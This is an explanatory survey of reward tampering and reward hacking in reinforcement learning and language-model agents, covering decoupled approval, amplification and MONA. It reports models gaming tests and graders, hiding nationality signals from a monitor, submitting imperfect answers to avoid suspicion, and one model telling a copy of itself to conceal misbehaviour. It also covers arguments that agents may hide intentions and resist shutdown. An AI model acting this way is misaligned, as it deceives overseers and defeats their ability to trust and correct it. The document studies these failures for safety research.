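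A standard agent maximises the rewards it will actually receive, including those from a reward function it has altered. It sets both values to +1 and collects everything. Under current-reward-function optimisation, an idea that goes back to Jürgen Schmidhuber, the agent at time k uses its present reward function to evaluate every future state it simulates. In symbols, with Θ_t for the reward function at time t, the objective changes from

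Σ R(S_t; Θ_t) to Σ R(S_t; Θ_k)

Replacing the reward function tomorrow no longer increases the value the agent assigns to a plan today. But the agent may have a reason to protect its current function. If it foresees that a corrected function would lead it to stop collecting rocks, it avoids the user and keeps collecting them. Everitt and colleagues therefore consider a second version that plans as if its current reward function will govern all its later actions. This agent has no reason to prevent a correction or to make one itself. In the example, it does not avoid the user, so it receives the correction and collects diamonds.

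The guarantee requires the reward function to affect the world only through the agent's actions. If other people could inspect the function, the agent might change it to persuade them that the agent would cooperate.

Everitt and colleagues do not require decoupled feedback for this method, but the agent uses its reward function to evaluate futures it may never enter. Leike and colleagues note that this works only if the reward model is accurate for those futures. One way to make it accurate is to train it on judgements of hypotheticals. ReQueST trains its reward model on judgements of imagined behaviour, and its agent then plans with that model.

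An agent can also give the reward function false information without changing the function itself. For example, a self-driving car might exploit a fault in its GPS receiver to appear to have arrived. One remedy is to calculate reward from the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its raw observations, since an agent that tapes a picture of a diamond to its camera may still believe there is no diamond. But the reward function then has to interpret those beliefs correctly, and judging whether it does could be as hard for people as judging the original task.

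### Reward learning that the agent cannot influence

Designers may want an agent that plans for corrections to its reward instead of ignoring them. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) shows how this can go wrong, using the example of a child who asks a parent which career to pursue and adopts whatever goal the parent names. A child who wants to be a banker would get a reward of 10 for becoming one, and a child who wants to be a doctor would get a reward of 1 for becoming one.

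Suppose the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor". The child asks the mother, because her answer leads to the easier goal. Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process "riggable" if the agent can push the expected result in a direction it prefers. Such an agent may even choose an action that leaves it worse off under every goal. If asking the mother reduced the child's reward by 5, the child would still ask her, since 10 − 5 for becoming a banker is more than 1 for becoming a doctor. But asking the father would have given 5 more reward under either goal.

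An agent can also manipulate the learning process without pushing it in one direction. In another example, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent normally earns a reward if its side wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two reward functions without swapping sides, so that it earns the reward if its opponent wins. Each function is still equally likely, so the agent hasn't rigged the process in this sense, but it can now earn its reward by losing on purpose, which is much easier than winning.

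Armstrong and colleagues therefore define a stronger condition, which they call "uninfluenceable". The environment μ determines which reward function R is right, and the agent's history h can only provide evidence about the environment:

P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) · P(μ | h)

If the parents always agree, the child's process meets this condition. Asking either parent reveals which career is right and cannot change the answer.

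Everitt and colleagues describe two ways to build such a process. In direct learning, which includes cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the agent tries to maximise the user's true reward and treats feedback only as evidence about it. The designers must specify how feedback relates to true reward, because the agent never observes that reward and so cannot learn the relationship. If they assume the user responds sensibly, the agent may misinterpret feedback that it has tampered with.

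The other way is to have the agent predict which reward function the user would have given it if it had followed a fixed, safe policy. The agent then maximises that function. In the grid example, the safe policy is to go to the user and stay there, so the agent predicts that the user would have rewarded diamonds. With this method, no one has to specify how feedback relates to true reward, but the agent needs a reliable causal model of how the user makes corrections. The agent might also ignore a correction that the user would not have made under the safe policy.

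Both kinds of agent still have a reason to seek information about the reward, possibly by interrogating the user by force. Neither method makes the user a better judge. If both parents are wrong about the child's career, an uninfluenceable process will learn their mistaken view.

### What each proposal requires

The table groups hypothetical feedback with decoupled feedback, as the 2021 paper does. "Option" means that researchers suggested the method as a possible addition.

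| Proposal | Amplification | Decoupled or hypothetical feedback | Other main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive reward modelling | Required when users cannot judge alone | Option | Errors do not grow from agent to agent |
| Debate | Does without | Does without | Truth is easier to defend than falsehood |
| ReQueST | Option | Required | The simulator is realistic enough to judge |
| Decoupled approval | Option | Required | Tampering affects every rating equally |
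| Planning with the current reward function | Does without | Does without, but needs accurate rewards for unvisited states | The reward function is private |
| Direct learning | Does without | Does without, though some forms provide it | Designers know how feedback relates to true reward |
| Counterfactual reward function | Does without | Does without, but predicts feedback the user never gave | The agent can learn how the user makes corrections |

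The last three methods address tampering but not the quality of the user's judgement. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their designs leave open how to specify a good reward function. Developers who used those designs for transit planning would still need amplification or some other way to judge the plans.

### How the two methods depend on each other

Decoupled approval requires a supervisor to foresee consequences, which is harder than waiting for an outcome and then evaluating it, as the user can in recursive reward modelling. The assumption that evaluating outcomes is easier than producing the right behaviour therefore gives less support to decoupled approval. For example, a planner may recognise a good transit network when she rides on it, but not know which of today's decisions would produce one. Her assistants would have to predict consequences as well as check finished work.

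Those assistants also learned from feedback. Suppose they learned to estimate costs in an earlier round with coupled feedback, in which they published each estimate before the planner rated it. Low estimates for bus schemes brought praise to the planning office, and on those days the planner rated everything more generously. The assistants therefore learned to underestimate the cost of buses.

In the present round, the planner relies on these estimates when she rates a query k. The rating that reaches the agent is

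d̃ = δ*(s, k) + e(k) + c_s′

where δ* is the rating an accurate supervisor would give, e(k) is the error that comes from the assistants, and c_s′ is the offset from tampering. The offset cancels out of the expected update, as before. The assistants' error depends on the query, so it remains.

For example, an accurate supervisor would rate a tram plan 7 and a bus plan 6, but the low cost estimates raise the bus plan's rating to 9. If tampering added 10 to both ratings, they would be 17 and 19. Decoupling removes the effect of the extra 10, but the agent still learns to prefer the bus plan.

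Decoupled feedback in the earlier round could have prevented this. The generous ratings would have gone to separately drawn estimates, both high and low, so low estimates would have gained no advantage. Developers therefore need to protect the feedback that trains the assistants as well as the feedback that trains the final agent.

The combination could also take a lot of human time and compute, because tampering makes decoupled feedback noisy, so the agent needs many more ratings. If a person has to consult several copies of a model for every rating, developers will need a reward model to supply most of the ratings.

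### One transit query through a combined system

Suppose a city uses a system X that advises on public transit and can also take actions such as publishing reports. The developers combine amplification with decoupled approval. A single training step might go as follows:

1. **X draws two actions.** It carries out one, publishing a passenger survey, and submits the other as a query: "Recommend extending the tram to the hospital." X writes the recommendation, so its wording can mislead the planner even though X drew the two actions independently.
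2. **The planner splits the question.** She asks about cost, passenger numbers and disruption. If she forgets maintenance, no assistant will assess it.
3. **Copies of an earlier X predict the consequences.** They may all make the same mistake, or repeat a bias from their own training.
4. **The planner combines the answers into a rating.** She has to decide how much a quicker trip to hospital in ten years' time is worth against years of roadworks. Her prediction of what residents will want may be wrong even if every forecast is right.
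5. **The rating reaches the training system.** By now, the survey may have affected it. If good publicity makes the planner more generous towards every proposal, decoupling cancels the effect on average. If the survey makes her favour trams in particular, the effect depends on the query and does not cancel.
6. **A reward model learns from the rating.** It then rates other recommendations in the planner's place. X may discover a kind of recommendation that the reward model overrates, such as one with an impressive list of benefits.
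7. **Training updates X.** Copies of the new X will assist the planner in the next round, and any remaining error goes with them. Even if the ratings were right, X may have learned to aim for something other than good transit.

Amplification is meant to reduce the failures in steps 2 to 4, and decoupling addresses step 5. More assistants might help the planner notice misleading wording in step 1, but she would have to rely on them to report it honestly. As another safeguard, Leike and colleagues suggest having one part of a system write a plan in ordinary language and another part carry it out after the user approves it. The planner could then reject the survey too, but the system would have to wait for her decision.

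Neither Christiano and colleagues nor Uesato and colleagues used people as supervisors in their main experiments, so their results do not show whether a person could do steps 2 and 4 for a difficult decision.

### Learning from real outcomes instead

David Silver, the first author of the AlphaZero paper, and Richard Sutton propose a different source of reward in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They expect agents to gain superhuman abilities by learning mainly from their own experience. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who works on reinforcement learning agents, quotes their plan for rewards and argues that it would fail.

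Silver and Sutton point out that the world offers many measurable results, such as costs, exam scores, crop yields and energy consumption. A neural network could select and combine these into a reward that suits the user's goal. For the goal "improve my fitness", it might use heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken. The user would also report how satisfied they were, and the developers would use those reports to adjust the network. Silver and Sutton argue that a small amount of human feedback could thus guide a large amount of independent learning.

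Unlike iterated amplification, real outcomes can correct a mistake that every adviser shares. If a planner and all her assistants overestimate how many people will ride the trams, they will eventually find out when the trams run empty. But to avoid a ten-year wait, developers would have to reward an earlier result, such as ticket sales in the first month, and someone would have to judge how well that predicts long-term success.

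Byrnes objects that an agent could raise the measurements without doing what the user wanted. It could attach the user's step counter to a paint shaker, drug the user to increase their hours of sleep, or force them to exercise endlessly. These examples treat the reward as fixed, whereas Silver and Sutton would let the user's feedback correct it. However, a satisfaction report that follows the agent's behaviour is coupled feedback, so the agent could learn to change the user's preferences, as the personal assistant did.

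Byrnes accepts that developers can correct today's agents by watching what they do, switching them off and changing the reward. He expects this to stop working once an agent can plan well enough in the real world to treat correction as an obstacle. Such an agent might hide its intentions until nobody could easily switch it off. His argument does not require the reward to come from measurements, so it also applies to an agent trained on amplified and decoupled judgements, if that training gives it the wrong goal.

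### Does a correct reward produce the right goal?

Training rewards behaviour, and more than one goal can lead to the same behaviour. If trams were the best choice in every training example, a system that favoured trams and a system that favoured good transit would receive the same rewards. Hubinger divides the problem into outer alignment, which is whether people would be happy with a model that pursued the training objective, and inner alignment, which is whether training will produce a model that pursues it.

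Amplification and decoupling both improve the training signal, so they mainly concern outer alignment. Everitt and colleagues say that their 2021 paper considers only outer alignment.

Byrnes explains how an agent that plans can have a goal that differs from its reward. Such an agent usually evaluates a plan with a learned estimate of future reward, not with the reward function itself. The estimate may be accurate for familiar situations but wrong for a new kind of plan. The reward function can correct it only after the agent has carried out the plan, which is too late if the plan was to copy itself to another computer. Byrnes compares this to people who never try an addictive drug because they judge in advance that it would be bad, even though it would feel rewarding. Some even take medicine that blocks the reward. An agent could likewise act to prevent its designers' reward from changing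 its goal.

One reply is to test for the problem. Leike and colleagues discuss a "reward-result gap", the difference between the reward model and the reward that the agent's behaviour appears to maximise. Developers train the reward model separately from the agent, so they can examine each one to find the source of a failure. They can also search for situations that make the agent misbehave. But an agent could pass these tests and still misbehave when developers aren't testing it.

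Hubinger proposes using the amplified supervisor to inspect the model's internal workings as well as its answers. The supervisor could inspect the model at intervals during training. Alternatively, developers could train the model directly to reduce the supervisor's estimate of the probability of catastrophic behaviour. Hubinger calls this relaxed adversarial training. He thinks checks during training are probably necessary to catch deception, since an already deceptive model might hide the evidence from a later inspection.

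An agent in REALab learned to bypass the tampering detector, which is a reason for caution about this kind of training. That detector was a fixed network, whereas an amplified supervisor would improve along with the model. Hubinger notes that the model could still become more capable than the supervisor inspecting it, and that hiding deception may be easier than finding it.

Hubinger suggests that supervisors might check for myopia instead, because a model that ignores the later consequences of its answers has no reason to deceive anyone for a future advantage. This check suits decoupled approval and the myopic forms of amplification. It is harder to apply to recursive reward modelling, whose agents are supposed to plan ahead. Supervisors could check that such an agent cares only about the current episode, but he expects this to be harder than checking one step at a time.

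How serious the problem is may also depend on where a system's behaviour comes from. Byrnes thinks kindness in today's language models is some evidence of good behaviour in future, because they acquired most of their habits by imitating human text. He does not apply this reasoning to agents that learn mainly from reward, and he reports that language models are already behaving more callously as reinforcement learning contributes more to their abilities.

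## What happens when language-model agents can influence their own feedback?

Language-model agents that can influence their own feedback sometimes learn to satisfy the grader instead of doing the task. Reinforcement learning has strengthened this tendency in some experiments, and some recent models cheat openly when tested. Decoupling helps less here than it did in REALab, because the text or program being judged can distort the judgement. MONA, Google DeepMind's myopic training method, prevents some exploits by rating each step without looking at what happened afterwards.

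### Which parts of training are coupled

When developers train a chatbot on comparisons, the model writes two answers and a judge picks the better one. In one sense the judge is assessing a hypothetical, because nobody has acted on either answer. For example, a planner might compare two recommendations for a tram line before either line is built. But she still has to read both, and an answer that flatters her or hides a weakness can raise its own rating. Decoupling would not help, because flattery raises the rating of whichever answer she reads, even if the user receives a different one.

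If the judge is a reward model, the text doesn't have to persuade a person. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026) studies meaningless text that fools such models.

Developers could instead tell the model how much to trust each rating. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) attach a description of the feedback's accuracy to every training example. Once the model is in use, they tell it that a highly accurate monitor is judging it. They tested this in two settings, one where the feedback rewarded bias and one where it rewarded agreement with the user. In both, the model behaved better than one trained directly on the same feedback. The method depends on developers knowing which of their feedback is poor.

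Agents that do long tasks usually receive coupled feedback. Suppose a coding agent spends three hours repairing a program, and then hidden tests or a model grader determine its reward. Any command it ran may have changed the files, the tests or the report that the grader sees. Ordinary reinforcement learning also gives early commands credit for the final grade, so the agent can learn to prepare an exploit long before the exploit increases its reward.

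The query is hard to separate from the action in such tasks, because testing a program means running it, including any code that interferes with the tests. Developers can keep the tests on a machine that the agent cannot reach, but the agent can still write a program that exploits gaps in what the tests check.

### From flattery to tampering

Two Anthropic studies examined how exploits can spread beyond the setting where a model learned them. According to Heath's summary, *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (Denison et al., 2024) showed that language models can progress from sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) to subtler tampering with their reward. The study used much weaker models than today's.

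In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues reported on reward hacking (exploiting a flawed reward) in production training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites this study among the evidence that training on open reward hacking makes models misbehave on other kinds of prompts. The 2026 paper attributes this to the model coming to treat the grader's approval as a separate goal from doing the task.

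One partial remedy is inoculation prompting, in which developers add an instruction during training that encourages reward hacking, then remove it before deployment. This narrows the gap between what they ask for and what they reward, though Højmark and colleagues note that the model may still generalise badly.

Reinforcement learning does not always produce reward hacking. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a failure to elicit it in Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, despite many variations, including different mixes of exploits and feedback on first attempts. Models of this size may find exploits too rarely for training to reinforce them.

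### Models that follow the grader

A model that does what its developers want behaves the same as one that does whatever its grader rewards, as long as the developers and the grader agree. To tell them apart, Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, trained two copies of the same model on invented documents that gave them different beliefs about the grader. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI leadership that preferred honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences.

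Both copies then got a coding task they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. If the copies behaved differently, their beliefs about the grader had affected what they did. Stating the grader's preference in a prompt would have been simpler, but a capable model might have disbelieved the prompt or recognised that it was being tested.

The researchers applied this method to two intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3 model, from early and late in a reinforcement learning run focused on capabilities.

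| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version already broke the promise at close to the 87 per cent rate before it read any documents. Believing that the grader rewarded honesty lowered its rate to 9 per cent, so its honesty seems to have depended largely on what it thought would earn reward.

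A second set of tests used harmless preferences, such as whether to write double quotation marks in code. On average across 14 coding evaluations, the model sided with the grader against users and developers more often as training continued. When the documents described conflicts between other parties' preferences, its behaviour changed comparatively little over training. This makes it less likely that the model had simply become more responsive to documents of any kind.

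Training OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests had a larger effect, raising the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

The o3 versions had received no safety training, so these results do not show how the released model behaves. But Højmark and colleagues doubt that ordinary safety training would reliably solve the problem. If developers penalise dishonesty in certain situations, the model may learn only that graders reward honesty in those situations. Similarly, using decoupling to remove the reward for tampering in one environment may not remove a habit learned in others.

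Reading a model's reasoning helps find this behaviour but may miss some cases. On tests designed to reveal the behaviour, the two o3 versions wrote about the grader in 30 to 32 per cent of transcripts but took final actions aimed at it in 39 to 42 per cent.

### How cheating affects a measured score

In June, METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to estimate the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software.

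METR considers a model to be cheating when it exploits bugs in the evaluation or uses a forbidden strategy. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model didn't need to alter the scoring process in either case, so both are closer to gaming than to tampering.

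The estimate depended heavily on how METR scored these attempts.

| How METR treated cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | None reported |

Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several informative long tasks, which is why the middle interval is so wide. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It also notes that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

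These scores measured the model and did not train it. But a developer training an agent on similar tasks would have to decide how to score the same behaviour, and a scorer that missed the cheating would reinforce it. METR's August investigation of agents at OpenAI, summarised in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), also found that the agents took a strong interest in an evaluation's scorer.

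### How MONA removes the reward for preparing an exploit

Farquhar and colleagues designed MONA to counter multi-step exploits, which they define as those where at least two steps are each necessary for the high reward but not sufficient alone. For example, an agent might write weak tests and then a poor program that passes them. A supervisor who looked at the tests might see nothing wrong.

Ordinary reinforcement learning trains the action at step i on its own reward and the rewards that follow:

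rᵢ + γ · rᵢ₊₁ + γ² · rᵢ₊₂ + …

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the weight given to later rewards. MONA drops the later rewards and trains each action on its immediate reward plus the overseer's approval, which the overseer gives without seeing what the action led to. To train a neural network this way, developers record a full attempt, split it into single steps, add the approval to each step's reward and make an ordinary policy-gradient update.

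Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments, using the same supervision for both methods in each.

**Writing tests and code.** A Gemini 1.5 Flash model read a programming problem and wrote ten tests. Another Gemini model rated whether each test was valid and correct, but not whether the tests covered the problem well. The first model then wrote a program, and its reward was the share of its own tests that the program passed, minus a small penalty for length. The test-writing reward had one-tenth the weight of the program's reward.

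Suppose a model can write either broad tests, of which its program passes seven out of ten, or narrow tests, of which it passes all ten. Every test is correct, so both sets get full marks from the rater. Ignoring the length penalty and any discounting of later rewards, the test-writing step receives the following credit:

| Tests | Reward for the tests | Reward for the program | Credit for test writing, ordinary training | Credit for test writing, MONA |
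|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Narrow | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.1 |

Ordinary training favours narrow tests because they make the next step easier. MONA gives narrow and broad tests the same credit, so the model has no reason to abandon broad tests, although it isn't taught to prefer them.

The experiment used 649 training problems, 500 evaluation problems and ten runs of each method. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was exploiting the reward heavily. On a list-sorting problem, it wrote the same test ten times with an already sorted list. Its program returned the list unchanged and passed every test. Later it often repeated one test and wrote a program that always returned the same value.

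The ordinary agent received more observed reward than the MONA agent but did worse on separate, high-quality tests. Both agents tried multi-step exploits during training, but only ordinary training reinforced them. Farquhar and colleagues told Gemini to act as a bad programmer because it was already too good at these problems to improve much. They think this instruction affected how it explored, so the result may not transfer directly to a model trying to write good code.

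**Reviewing loans.** In the second environment, a model summarised a loan application without revealing the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan using only the summary. A monitor penalised any reference to nationality. The reward for the decision was 1 if it matched the label in the data and −1 otherwise.

Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality always predicted the label, while the applicant's finances predicted it only 70 per cent of the time. A model that used finances alone could therefore average at most

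0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4

The ordinary agent exceeded this limit, while the MONA agent stayed close to it. Both almost entirely avoided the monitor's penalty. When the researchers swapped only the nationality in an application, the ordinary agent's score fell sharply, but the MONA agent's score barely changed.

The ordinary agent had hidden clues to applicants' nationality in the tone of its summaries. For a Welsh applicant with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113, it described her debt-to-income ratio as very low. When the same applicant was English, it warned that she had very little disposable income. In the data, Welsh applicants were always labeled "accept" and English applicants "reject".

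In one experiment, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the monitor, so it rewarded references to nationality, but the agent still hid them. They think the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality, and that this influenced which strategies it discovered. Removing a monitor from training therefore does not guarantee that a model will reason openly.

The third environment was Camera Dropbox, the grid world in which an agent can block a camera and collect a reward twice. Heath reports from DeepMind's released data that, in the neural-network version, ordinary training ended with the exploit in 91.5 per cent of cases and the intended behaviour in 7.7 per cent. MONA ended with the intended behaviour in 99.9 per cent of cases and never with the exploit.

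MONA also worked when the agent started with a policy that always used the exploit. The agent unlearned the exploit in about as many steps as it took to learn the task from scratch. This suggests that MONA changes which behavior training rewards, rather than only making exploits harder to discover.

Farquhar and colleagues also tried a fourth environment, in which two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. The researchers expected ordinary training to produce collusion. The agents experimented with colluding, for instance by using the size of a first bid to signal how much they could pay, but never did so consistently. The test was inconclusive because the two training methods led to the same behaviour.

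### MONA and decoupled approval

Both MONA and decoupled approval train the agent on judgements of an action's expected consequences and give the action no credit for later ratings. But under MONA the supervisor rates the action the agent takes, so the agent could still gain from an action that immediately makes the supervisor rate more generously. Decoupled approval is designed to prevent this. Farquhar and colleagues describe the approaches as similar but say decoupled approval makes stronger assumptions.

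Neither method prevents an exploit contained entirely in the text or program being judged. In the coding environment, a program could recognise the test inputs and return the expected answer for each, which would earn full marks under MONA. Grading a separately sampled program would not help, because any program with this trick would pass.

Farquhar and colleagues argue that exploits of a single step are often easier to detect than exploits that span several steps. They advise developers to keep each step small enough for the overseer to evaluate accurately, and well below the size that could do unacceptable damage. This might severely restrict a very capable agent. A comparison of two chatbot answers already concerns a single step, so MONA does not protect against a flattering answer.

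### What MONA gives up

MONA agents miss good strategies that their overseer cannot understand. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that top players first thought was a blunder but that later proved brilliant. An overseer rating the move in advance would probably have rejected it, so an agent trained with MONA would have been unlikely to learn it.

The method can still improve on the overseer's behaviour. If the approval for an action equals the reward an expert would go on to earn after it, a MONA agent does at least as well as the expert over the whole task, because at every step it takes the action that would be best if the expert took over afterwards. An agent that only imitated the expert could not improve on the expert in this way.

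Developers can trade some safety for performance by letting the agent plan a few steps ahead and relying on approval beyond that. In a version of Camera Dropbox where the agent needed several boxes to block the camera, it could plan further ahead without learning the exploit. But developers of a real system would not know how many steps the shortest exploit takes. Planning further ahead can also reduce the agent's reward. Farquhar and colleagues constructed a decision problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead scores 91 and one that looks two steps ahead scores −91.

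In 2025, they advised against using MONA for the systems of the time, because developers could probably still detect and correct reward hacking before it did catastrophic harm. They recommended more monitoring first, but warned that training against a weak monitor, like treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, favours whatever gets past it.

### When approval depends on outcomes

MONA's protection weakens as approval comes to depend more on what the agent achieves. Farquhar and colleagues describe a range of options, from the safest to ordinary reinforcement learning:

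| How the overseer decides on approval | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Predicts how she would finish the task herself | She rejects plans that she could not carry out |
| Predicts how useful the action will be if the agent continues | The agent can mislead her about the present action |
| Relies on a more powerful predictor, such as a prediction market | The predictor may foresee a high reward without revealing that it comes from an exploit |
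| Finishes the task herself in a simulator | The agent can steer her into completing an exploit |
| Has the agent finish the task in a simulator | The agent can use any exploit that works in the simulator |
| Waits for the real outcome and calculates reward from it | The method becomes ordinary reinforcement learning |

The main language-model experiments used the second option. The frozen-model experiment described earlier used the loan task. The agent wrote a summary, and then the frozen model made the decision. The summary's approval depended on whether that decision matched the label. Although the agent was still myopic, it learned to convey nationality through the summary's tone, and the frozen model responded to the tone.

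An amplified supervisor would often fall under the third option because she relies on copies of a model to predict consequences. In the loan task, the copies might detect the hidden signal and correctly predict a high score without giving the reason, and she would then approve the exploit. To prevent this, she would have to ask both how large the predicted reward is and what produces it.

### Replications and alternatives

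Heath's independent extension repeated the simpler tabular version of Camera Dropbox. Heath checked the neural-network result using DeepMind's released data but did not repeat the full training, so the 91.5 per cent figure is not a second measurement. Most of Heath's short experiments with learned approval used only one run per setting.

Repeating the language-model experiments would be harder. Farquhar and colleagues published prompts, settings and transcripts, but their reinforcement learning procedure includes proprietary details that they could not share. Another laboratory would have to use its own procedure, and that change could itself cause a different result.

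*Steering RL Training* compares the main alternatives to MONA on coding tasks. In these methods, a monitor flags suspected reward hacking, and developers either penalise the flagged attempts or exclude them from training. With perfectly accurate flags, the methods prevented reward hacking, and the model performed at least as well as one trained where hacking was impossible. Less accurate monitors still reduced hacking but tended to make the model worse at coding. MONA needs no such monitor, but it requires a useful judgement of every step.

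### What laboratories disclose about graders

Developers have published several examples of models reasoning about graders. Højmark and colleagues cite two from Anthropic's system cards, the reports that accompany its new models. Early training versions of Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would check and adapted their answers accordingly. A Claude Mythos model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then submitted an imperfect solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

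According to METR's June post, OpenAI avoids training against a model's written reasoning, which reduces the pressure on the model to hide its intentions. OpenAI also extensively monitors its internal use of models, and it shared information about incidents with METR. METR found it reassuring that these practices had exposed cheating and concealment, since they might also expose more serious problems.

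But in some of the incidents, the model tried to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR therefore warns that a future model with fewer visible faults might only be better at evading detection. It says evaluators could not determine whether this was the case through an ordinary evaluation before release, because they would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

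METR's post does not explain how OpenAI grades long tasks during training, how often people check the grades that models give, or what prevents an agent from reaching a grader's files. Without this information, outsiders cannot tell how much of an agent's feedback is coupled or how well OpenAI protects that feedback.

The terms of access also limit what evaluators can publish. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI reviewed the post before publication. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result, but OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on private information.

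According to the news site The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to examine whether specific reinforcement learning runs reinforced the misbehaviour seen in incidents and whether the developer's planned remedies would address the cause. A full investigation could take weeks or months.
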